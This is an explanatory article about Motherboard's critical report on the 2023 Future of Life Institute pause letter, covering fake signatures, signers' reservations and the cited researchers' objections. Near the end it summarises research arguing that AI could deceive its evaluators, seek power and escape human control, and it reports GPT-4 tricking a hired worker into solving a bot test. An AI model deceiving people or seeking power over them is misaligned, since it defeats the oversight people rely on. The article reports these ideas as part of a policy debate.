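# Motherboard's "Huge Mess" Report on the 2023 AI Pause Letter

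## The letter, the Motherboard article and the word "mess"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed it. Within days Chloe Xiang covered the reaction for Motherboard, Vice's technology section, in *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Xiang reported that some signatures were false, that a researcher whose work FLI cited had objected, and that FLI had taken money from Musk. Other writers repeated these charges, and a few also used the word "mess".

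### What FLI asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the wider public first saw it on 28 and 29 March. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, the large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that FLI used as its threshold. On 29 March, Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023) dated that release to two weeks earlier. Staff at FLI, which was founded in 2014, wrote the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signers first learned of the text when FLI asked them to sign.

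The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly called on all labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would jointly write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI added that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. It wanted research to focus on improving existing systems, including their accuracy, transparency and robustness.

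There was also a policy programme. FLI wanted AI developers to work with policymakers on governance, and it named seven things as the minimum:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- an auditing and certification ecosystem
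- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions with enough resources to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

(The FAQ page counts six. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, ran watermarking and auditing together in one bullet point, which probably explains the difference.)

The letter's proposals are short on detail. FLI named no regulator, sketched no liability rule, and did not publish its fuller policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, until 12 April. The threshold for the pause was also loose. On its FAQ page, FLI responded to the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means by suggesting the total computation in a training run as a workable proxy. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months. A critic could fairly call the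 proposals thin, but a reader of the Motherboard article would have had trouble finding out that the letter made any.

### What Xiang reported

Xiang opens by reporting that the letter had "more than 30,000" signers, but that some had walked back their positions, some notable names were fake, and many more AI researchers disagreed with the whole approach.

Xiang next quotes FLI's mission of reducing catastrophic and existential risk and ties it to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Xiang describes longtermism more harshly, as "a kind of secular religion" that preaches the pursuit of massive wealth to spend on the problems of far-future humans, and names Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a recent adherent. The pursuit of wealth is an addition, since a person can care a great deal about the far future and have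 no opinion about getting rich. Xiang then mentions Musk's $10 million donation to FLI in 2015. All of this comes before the article quotes any of the letter.

Xiang then quotes the letter's call for a pause, its passage on shared safety protocols, and its assurance that FLI did not want to stop AI development in general. The seven policy measures come two paragraphs after the quoted passage, and Xiang never mentions them.

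The article lists notable signers, describes the false names that got onto the list before FLI cleaned it up, and then turns to people with reservations, two of whom had signed. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and AI researcher, had told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, tweeted that a six-month pause was perhaps not the best idea, though the letter had interesting things in it.

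Four outright critics take up most of the rest of the article, and their objections differ more than the headline suggests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the first paper in FLI's footnotes. She complained that the letter misused that research, which was about existing language models. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the same paper and the founder of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause whatever came after GPT-4 while not addressing GPT-4's own problems. She cited badly paid African workers left with trauma, and large-scale data theft.

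Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter misdirection and its proposed remedy vague and ineffective. Luccioni wanted rules that force companies to disclose training data and capabilities, or laws on where and when anyone may use these models. Luccioni is the only critic who spoke to Motherboard directly, and most of the other criticism comes from Twitter.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that the long-term worries were valid but thought people kept using them to draw attention away from present harms. Narayanan also argued that exaggerating what the models could do would encourage companies to lock them down further, making it harder for outsiders to deal with the security risks. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in Narayanan's newsletter, makes a fuller case and addresses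 FLI's fears one by one. On propaganda, for instance, it argues that disinformation is harder to distribute than to write, and that open-source models good enough to write it had been around for a while without any prominent use of that kind. That claim can be checked, but Xiang's readers got only the conclusion that FLI's questions were "nonsense" and "ridiculous".

None of the four was defending the labs. Luccioni wanted more regulation than existed, and Gebru accused FLI of being too lenient toward GPT-4.

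Xiang gives some space to the letter's supporters. At a press conference on the Wednesday, Bengio said that governments and other governance bodies needed the six months to understand, audit and verify AI systems. He also warned of a dangerous concentration of power and of a conflict between democratic values and the way companies were developing these tools. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, described a worst case in which humans gradually lose control over civilisation, and a current risk that unelected people at technology companies gain too much influence. Xiang immediately responds that these comments deal with the broad future, contain hints of fear-mongering and lack "a single concrete measure beyond the six-month pause". The article ends with comments from Gebru.

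The verdict is about the comments, and given what Xiang reports of them, it is harsh but arguable. Bengio did name a use for the six months, though "audit and verify" is closer to a purpose than to a measure. The verdict does not hold for the letter, but a reader who has only the article will almost certainly apply it there, because nothing in the article contradicts that reading. Xiang had already summed up the critics as saying that FLI was feeding hype instead of "listing or calling for concrete action on harms that exist today". The letter's proposals on watermarking, auditing and liability, which the article omits, would all bear on systems already on the market in March 2023. They also overlap with what some of the critics wanted. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published a formal reply on 31 March in which they agreed with some of FLI's measures but complained that the hype overshadowed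 them, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, explained the decision to sign largely in terms of regulation, transparency and oversight. The missing policy list seems the article's most serious fault, since it makes the dispute look like one between people with proposals and people without any.

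### The date, and the 30,000 signers

Xiang's article was most likely published on 29 or 30 March. It places the letter's publication on "Tuesday" and the press conference on "Wednesday", which were 28 and 29 March, so it cannot be earlier than the 29th. It is also unlikely to be much later, because reporters use weekdays without dates only for recent events. Xiang quotes tweets by both Bender and Gebru but does not mention their formal reply of Friday 31 March, which suggests that the article came out before the reply.

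That makes the figure of 30,000 look odd. Kahn (2023), writing in the business magazine Fortune early on 29 March, reported more than 1,100 signers. A day later, Fortune (2023) gave more than 1,200 in a photo caption and more than 1,300 in the text. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by Friday the 31st. Xiang's figure is over sixteen times as large.

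The likelier explanation is that two counts were in circulation, though someone at Vice may have updated the sentence later. On 31 March, the day of the Reuters report, Akhil also wrote in FLI's newsletter that "over 30,000" people had signed. Xiang reports that FLI had stopped showing new signatures while it checked each one, so the public list would have lagged far behind the number who had filled in the form. FLI's FAQ page of the same date, which the institute said it would keep updating, mentions over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together exceed the Reuters total.

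Later counts also suggest that the March figure of more than 30,000 included names that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not yet vetted. The Columbia Journalism Review reported more than 20,000 signers in mid-April, a PDF that FLI made on 5 May gives 27,565, and the web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. It is hard to see how the total could have fallen below 28,000 by May unless FLI had dropped some of those names or was still checking them.

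So the 30,000 was probably FLI's own gross count, and Xiang could have had it from the start. The article has no revision note, but it may have been updated silently, since 30,000 names by 29 or 30 March would have been fast. Either way, the number is hard to reconcile with FLI's assurance to Motherboard, in the same article, that all signatories were "independently verified through direct communication". That may have been true of the prominent names, but FLI can hardly have contacted 30,000 people in three days.

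### Where "mess" came from

The word "mess" appears in the headline of Xiang's article but not in the text, including the quotations.

Bender used the word "mess" before Motherboard did, calling the letter a "hot mess" in a Twitter thread on the night of 28–29 March, within hours of the letter's appearance. Xiang quotes Bender's tweets, so the headline may well echo that phrase with the adjective changed, though nothing in the article confirms this. Bender was attacking the letter's content, but "huge mess" has a broader meaning in the headline because the article is also partly about a badly run signature list.

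Other outlets used Bender's phrase "hot mess" independently of Motherboard. The news agency AFP put it in a headline on 30 March, and The Star, a Malaysian daily, ran the story the next day as *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023). Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* also quoted the phrase and attributed it to Bender. That piece found some of the criticism worthwhile but still favoured slowing down, so a writer could repeat the phrase without rejecting the pause.

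The complaints behind the word "mess" also spread separately from it. In a mailing-list exchange that Young (2023) passed on, the researcher Georg Rehm told colleagues on 30 March that the letter was "nothing but hype" and referred them to Bender's essay about it. On the same day, Meyer (2023) collected much hostile commentary for Fortune in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported the charges of hype and fear-mongering, plus one largely absent from Xiang's article, that the letter favoured the incumbent companies. On the link with longtermism, PopSci's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* drew on the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that longtermists had talked up the technology they now feared. Reuters interviewed researchers whose work FLI had cited. The Guardian reported much the same complaints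 under a headline that used the word "controversy" rather than "mess".

Fewer pieces can be traced to Motherboard. The blogger Birchler (2023), in *That "Let's Pause AI" Letter is a Mess*, linked to Xiang's article, quoted Luccioni from it and recommended it as a good breakdown of why the letter was "kinda dumb". The title plainly comes from Motherboard. Leonhard, a futurist, posted the link with Bender's quotation beneath it and added no comment. PC Gamer drew on several reports, citing the Guardian and Reuters for the researchers' criticism, and Vice for the fake signatures of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The Columbia Journalism Review cited Xiang by name for Narayanan's objections but did not use the word "mess".

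PC Gamer's paragraph on the false names relies on Vice, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The charge of hype is better supported because several newsrooms reported it separately, but the same people often appear in their coverage. Bender appears in Vice, Platformer, Computing, the Columbia Journalism Review and the mailing-list thread, so a count of hostile articles from that week would overstate the number of independent critics. Reuters did the most to broaden the range of critics, with four experts who objected after FLI had cited their work.

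## The signatures: false names and signers with doubts

The online publication Pirate Wires also noticed the false names. Gorrell followed the list for about a day in its report, *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. OpenAI publicly denied one of the entries. The sequence of events is fairly clear from these reports, although a few steps depend on Gorrell alone.

### How the false names got onto the list

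*Why They're Worried*, a study of early signers by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reports that FLI wrote personally to researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication, and that hundreds of them signed. FLI also put a form on the letter's web page that anyone could fill in. The Guardian reported that the letter had no verification protocols at launch, and people watching the page saw Yann LeCun's name appear and later vanish. Apparently the form published names immediately, and someone at FLI deleted false ones after noticing them.

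FLI had shown the letter to journalists under embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish before a set time. The embargo probably ended at midnight in New York at the start of 29 March, because TIME published Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, at 12.01am. Gorrell reports that before the embargo ended, the names at the top of the list included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Carrier Management (2023), a trade magazine for insurers, also reported that Altman's name was on the list on the Tuesday night, and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, as saying that he had not signed.

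Altman's entry could do more damage than the others because it made him appear to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. In fact, he criticized the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune (2023) reported at the end of May. He did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk at that time.

LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. The post's ID number dates it to shortly before 11pm in New York on 28 March. Whoever added Xi Jinping's name misspelled "People's Republic of China" and listed a string of decorations for him, including the Order of the Golden Eagle. These details suggest that nobody read the entry before it was published.

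Gorrell emailed FLI that night about the Altman and Gates signatures. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president and board secretary, replied that both were fake, and that FLI had removed them when it learned of them and "tightened our vetting process". After the embargo ended and the letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name reappeared. The next day "Ja Rule", the name of an American rapper, was at the top of the list.

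FLI then stopped displaying new names. In a notice above the list, which by then had just over 1,100 names, FLI cited "high demand" and said it was still collecting signatures while its vetting caught up. The notice, as Gorrell reproduces it, does not mention false names.

That makes five false entries that reporters identified by name: Altman, Gates, Xi, LeCun and Ja Rule. Neither FLI nor the press seems to have published a total. The signature counts give only a very loose ceiling. Struckman and Kupiec put the signatures at over 50,000 within two months, whereas a copy of the Future of Life Institute's page from 23 February 2026 shows 33,705. If both figures are right, FLI left more than 16,000 names out of its public count. Duplicates and people who never confirmed an email address could make up most of those, so the number of impostures may be far smaller. (By August 2026 the count had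 dropped by another 1,895. FLI does not appear to have explained why.)

### What FLI had checked

Xiang reported an assurance of independent verification "through direct communication" for all signatories. But in its own notice, FLI claimed independent and direct verification only for "the signatures near the top of the list", and on its FAQ page two days later it again vouched only for the names at the top.

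The two versions are worded so similarly that they probably come from the same assurance, with the restriction to the top of the list dropped somewhere between FLI and the article. FLI's press contact may have put it loosely, or Xiang may have meant something narrower than the sentence suggests, since it directly follows a list of well-known signers and a mention of staff at Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

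The narrower claim is believable for the people FLI had approached itself, because it had already been in contact with them and didn't need to work out afterwards who they were. But in the first day or so, a place at the top of the list didn't guarantee that a signature was real, since Gorrell reports that Altman, Gates and Ja Rule appeared there.

Reporters therefore had to check names one at a time. Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed. Gorrell relied on Tegmark's word that Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that some of the names had shocked them, and that they "didn't trust any of it" because the list was basically impossible to vet. A handful of false entries had cast doubt on hundreds of signatures, including those FLI had spent weeks collecting.

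### Whether a leak explains it

On its FAQ page of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media, which let people "maliciously" add names before FLI was ready to publish widely. FLI said it had since improved its process.

The timing supports part of this. Altman and Gates were on the list before the embargo ended, and LeCun's denial came about an hour before TIME's story. The letter's text was also still changing. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a version that names "the currently-being-trained GPT-5", a phrase missing from the final text. Wired later added a note that an earlier draft contained an error, most likely this one, since OpenAI told the magazine it was not training GPT-5.

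The leak does not explain what Gorrell saw afterwards. Altman's name returned after the embargo ended, and Ja Rule's appeared after Aguirre had written that FLI had tightened its vetting. Gorrell is the only source for this, and hedges a little on Ja Rule, who "seems to have appeared". Still, the notice pausing the list fits Gorrell's account, because FLI would hardly have needed to stop displaying names if the first fix had worked.

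A leak can explain how strangers found the form early, but the more basic problem was the form's design. It would have published whatever they typed at any time, and many more people were visiting the page after the official launch. "Maliciously" may also be too strong for some of the entries, since the one for Xi Jinping with a Golden Eagle looks more like a joke mocking the form.

FLI could simply have checked names before posting them. In an online discussion of the letter, someone who had helped to run an earlier internet petition said that two organisers had read every name before it was posted, going through new ones every hour or two and holding back any they were unsure about. The same person estimated that checking emails from prominent signers would delay their names by 6 to 48 hours, and thought the delay worthwhile for a list that people could trust. In an afternoon, two people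 could have read the 1,100 names that FLI had on display, though 30,000 would have taken much longer. The Center for AI Safety built a system for confirming work email addresses before launching its statement in May, according to someone who helped with the statement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now puts every signature it publishes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its vetting team. It calls a signature "verified" only if there has also been direct contact with the signer or a public declaration that anyone can look up online. The same explanation accompanies the signatory list for the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), so the rules probably apply to FLI's letters in general. FLI gives no date for them. The pause letter's page also provides an address for anyone who finds their name there in error.

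### Who backed out

Xiang's other criticism of the list was that signatories "walked back their positions". Xiang gives two examples, but Marcus is a poor one. He called the letter imperfect but right in spirit, which is an endorsement with a reservation, and Xiang reports no earlier, more favorable statement that he could have walked back.

Mostaque is a better example of a signer with doubts. In Wired's report he called for putting commercial priorities aside to "take a pause for the good of everyone", but in his tweet he expressed doubts about a six-month pause. He could have held both views if he wanted a pause of a different length or kind, but the tweet is clearly less committed. Neither Mostaque nor Marcus is reported to have asked FLI to remove his name.

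The charge grew as other outlets took it up. In the Guardian's opening sentence, some signatories "were revealed to be fake, and others backed out on their support". These were two separate complaints placed side by side, and the rest of the Guardian's article names nobody who had backed out. On 2 April an Indian news site joined them together. Republic World's *Letter signed by Elon Musk & others demanding pause on AI research* (2023), which cites the Guardian, reported that several people withdrew their support after the discovery that signatures might not be authentic. By then the doubts of two people who had stayed on the list had turned into a walkout over fraud. (The Guardian's account of the fakes travelled too, and reached South Korea in Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.)

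Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing. Xiang does not mention him. Wired attributed his withdrawal to the debate among scientists about the best demands to make at that moment, not to the false names, and The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, repeated the explanation. Holstein was still worried about the pace of AI, and told Wired that the field was "very much in a 'move fast and break things' phase". Others may have withdrawn quietly, but Republic World's account of withdrawals names no one and looks like a misreading of the Guardian.

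FLI responded on the FAQ page that signers did not have to agree with the letter "a hundred percent", and that full consensus on such difficult issues was unlikely. That is a reasonable rule for an open letter, but if people could sign while rejecting the six-month pause, the length of the list is weak evidence that the signers wanted one.

### Signing without agreeing

In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec studied the letter's signers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers connected to MIT. Their 143 emails asked for a half-hour interview and offered two online questionnaires for those short of time. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

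Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk had not expected one either. Some liked the idea. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and give everyone a chance to breathe. But others rejected much of the letter they had signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

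They signed to be heard. Several, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, hoped to reach regulators. Winfield said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Vardi cared most that technology leaders, some of them from industry, were saying publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Signers with such motives could consider the letter a success even if they thought the pause was hopeless.

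The interviews also show that the letter's supporters and critics shared some concerns. A few interviewees shared FLI's fear of extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4. Most were more concerned about existing or near-term problems, such as misinformation, job losses, better phishing emails and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some objected to the abusive conditions in which people label training data. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru criticized the letter over several of the same harms.

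The signers disagreed widely about remedies. All wanted some regulation, but Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, while Vardi and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About a quarter of the people they approached took part, and the extra emails to MIT skewed the sample towards Tegmark's university. Early signers, many of whom FLI had invited, are also not representative of the tens of thousands who later filled in the form. The study is therefore good evidence that serious researchers signed with large reservations, but it gives little indication of how common such reservations were across the whole list.

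Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism, so signers might also have found it convenient to say they had always had doubts. At least one signer, however, had expressed doubts from the start. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired in its report of 29 March that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not worried about existential dangers. He had signed because he wanted people to get some experience of how others could use and misuse GPT-4 before companies raced to build its successor.

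## The researchers whose work the letter cited

Unlike the people who signed the letter, the researchers cited in its footnotes had not chosen to appear in it, and five of them objected publicly within three days. Xiang reported only Bender's complaint about the citations, which was a bigger problem for FLI than the Motherboard article suggests.

### The sentence and its footnote

The dispute is over the letter's opening sentence, in which the Future of Life Institute warned that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed "profound risks to society and humanity", which it said were "shown by extensive research". The footnote lists twelve works alphabetically, so Bender's paper comes first only because of her surname.

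Seven of the twelve works are mainly about AI more capable than anything that existed in 2023. Three are books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The other four are papers by Joseph Carlsmith, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, and by Richard Ngo.

The remaining five deal mainly with existing systems or with AI of the near future. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* is largely about machine learning already in use. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, sets out 21 risks, including discrimination and toxic language. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues looked at how language models might affect the labour market. The other two are the Stochastic Parrots paper and a paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen. Each of the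 five objectors co-wrote one of these two papers.

### What Stochastic Parrots argues

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They argue that such a model never has access to what words mean, because it learns only to predict text from the text around it. They call it a "stochastic parrot", "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Readers supply the meaning, because people automatically look for an intention behind fluent language.

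Much of the paper is about the models' environmental impact, expense and training data. It cites an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The researchers point out that the people who suffer most from climate change, such as those in the Maldives or Sudan, are among the least likely to benefit from English-language software.

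Bender and colleagues also worry about training data. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The researchers argue that scraping more of the web does not fix this sort of skew and produces datasets too large to document. They want developers to budget for documentation at the start and to collect only as much data as they can document.

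They describe how a model can repeat slurs and stereotypes, reveal personal information from its training data, or write cheap propaganda for extremist recruiters. They also mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software mistranslated his "good morning" post as "attack them".

None of these harms depends on the machine being intelligent, and several arise because people mistake its output for the work of something that understands. This is why the citation annoyed Bender so much. Vice reported her tweet saying that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment.

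The paper gives FLI some support. Near the end, Bender and her colleagues warn that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", which is close to the letter's "profound risks to society". They also wanted researchers to stop and think before building ever larger models, and FLI was asking for a pause in the race to build "ever-larger" ones. The paper would have been a reasonable citation for the pause itself, but FLI attached it to a sentence about human-competitive intelligence, which Bender and her colleagues did not think the machines had.

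### The authors' reply

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a formal reply on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its title, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, has a small history in it. The paper's fourth author appears there, and in FLI's footnote, under the joke name "Shmitchell". Bender (2021), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides, gives her real name, Margaret Mitchell, and credits three more collaborators whom the paper does not list. (The news report *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) has all four listed authors pushed out of Google and working at DAIR. In fact the paper puts Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major at the University of Washington, and Mitchell was by then at Hugging Face.)

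The four began by agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their example, provenance and watermarking systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. In the paper, watermarking appears as a question about whether developers could build models whose text would be detectable, so "proposed" is a slight overstatement, though the recommendations do overlap.

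Their complaint was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures. They accused FLI of addressing none of the harms already under way, and named three:

- companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem
- power concentrating in a few hands

The four were right that the letter mentions neither workers nor data, but they overstated their case on the other two points, because FLI had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and had written that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The four quoted that last point with approval, adding that the decisions should not fall to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing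 automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems.

They also disliked FLI's hope that a pause would let society "adapt". They thought this treated the technology's course as fixed, when it was a series of decisions made for profit. They wanted regulation to enforce transparency. Companies would have to make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output.

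FLI had carelessly listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. In one of their sharpest points, the four replied in a footnote that eugenics had done real harm and was still going on.

### Which critics FLI had cited

Motherboard identifies only Bender as a cited author. It quotes Gebru on GPT-4's existing problems but doesn't mention that she co-wrote the same paper, which makes the objection look more isolated than it was.

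Sasha Luccioni and Arvind Narayanan, the other two main critics in the article, do not appear in FLI's footnotes. Several footnotes shorten the author list to "et al.", but the references in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) name all 23 authors for the Weidinger paper, which has the longest list, and neither critic is among them. Xiang never claims that FLI cited them. They were outside experts who thought the letter was wrong, which is a good reason to quote them, but they were not complaining about how it used their own work.

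Xiang's summary, which uses the words "nonsense" and "ridiculous", also makes Narayanan's view sound harsher than Narayanan's own tweet does. To Xiang's credit, the next paragraph quotes the tweet in full, starting with "I think these are valid long-term concerns". The insults and the concession may have been about different questions, but a reader who stopped at the summary would think Narayanan dismissed the long-term concerns entirely.

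Reuters devoted a story to the citation dispute on 31 March, reporting that four cited experts had concerns: Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen. McMillan-Major, who signed the DAIR statement the same day, was a fifth. A later correction to the Reuters story dealt only with FLI's donors.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that FLI was treating "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

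Dori-Hacohen's objection was different. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems weaker than human-level can also contribute to existential risk, though they do not deny that some worries about human-level AI are valid. They borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's prospects itself but makes a catastrophe more likely. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

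AI could work in a similar way. If governments believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, cut corners on safety and fund autonomous weapons, all of which would make other dangers harder to manage. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," Dori-Hacohen told Reuters. Fox Business reported that she agreed with some of the letter but objected to how FLI had used her research. Her position differs from that of critics who regard existential risk as a distraction.

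Reuters also reported that Hendrycks, a cited author who directs the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. Russell and Tegmark signed the letter, as did Zachary Kenton, one of Weidinger's 22 co-authors, and Michael Osborne, who wrote the Cohen paper with Cohen and Marcus Hutter. So two of the twelve works had authors who objected, and at least five had an author who backed the letter. That count overstates the independent support, since Tegmark runs FLI and Russell advised on the text.

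### Tegmark's defence of the citations

Tegmark told Reuters that critics were reading too much into a footnote. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said. He added that it did not mean they endorsed the letter, or that FLI endorsed everything they thought.

Tegmark's test is fair as a general rule about citation, and even strict, since most writers claim only that a work supports a sentence, not that its authors would endorse the sentence. By that test, FLI should not have cited Stochastic Parrots, because its four authors objected to the very sentence that cited it. In their statement, they put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and treat it as imaginary.

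FLI does a bit better on the looser test. If weak systems can seriously damage society, stronger ones presumably can too, and FLI never wrote that *only* human-competitive systems are dangerous. This argument works quite well for Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, whose paper is compatible with the sentence even though its emphasis is nearly the opposite. It works much less well for Stochastic Parrots, because Bender and colleagues warned that crediting these systems with understanding was itself a source of harm, and FLI cited them in support of a sentence that credits AI systems with intelligence.

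FLI had better support elsewhere in the footnote. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, and can make and carry out plans. He breaks the danger into six steps:

1. Such systems become feasible by 2070.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe ones prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.
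4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power over humans.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them. The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) raise a similar worry in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, based on how developers train current models. People reward a model for answers that look good to them, so a sufficiently capable model could learn to deceive the people judging it, and might then pursue its own goals once in use. In a revised version, they name Russell, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Cohen among earlier writers who thought that AI that escaped human control could threaten civilisation.

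So the sentence has real backing, though "shown" is too strong. Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective. Ngo and colleagues describe their paper as defending hypotheses, and observe that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts with little grounding in modern machine learning. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), complain that the field "lacks a grounded discussion of risk". FLI could accurately have written "As many researchers have argued". If it had done so and had not cited Stochastic Parrots, it would have had little to apologise for.

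### Whether "human-competitive" was hype

FLI wrote in the letter that contemporary AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report. Both companies had an interest in making GPT-4 look good, so the critics had some grounds for suspicion. FLI could still have been right about AI even if it cited the wrong paper.

The Future of Life Institute went further in its FAQ of 31 March, describing current systems as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". It assumed that AI could be built to compete with the best humans at almost anything, and sooner than many had expected, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." FLI replied to people who still thought this was hype that existing systems could do damage anyway. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could propose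 biochemical weapons, and GPT-4 had tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

For 2023, "human-competitive" was too strong if it meant doing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures this fairly directly, by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, two and a half years after the letter, the best agent managed 2.5%. (This is the same Mazeika whose paper with Hendrycks is in FLI's footnote.)

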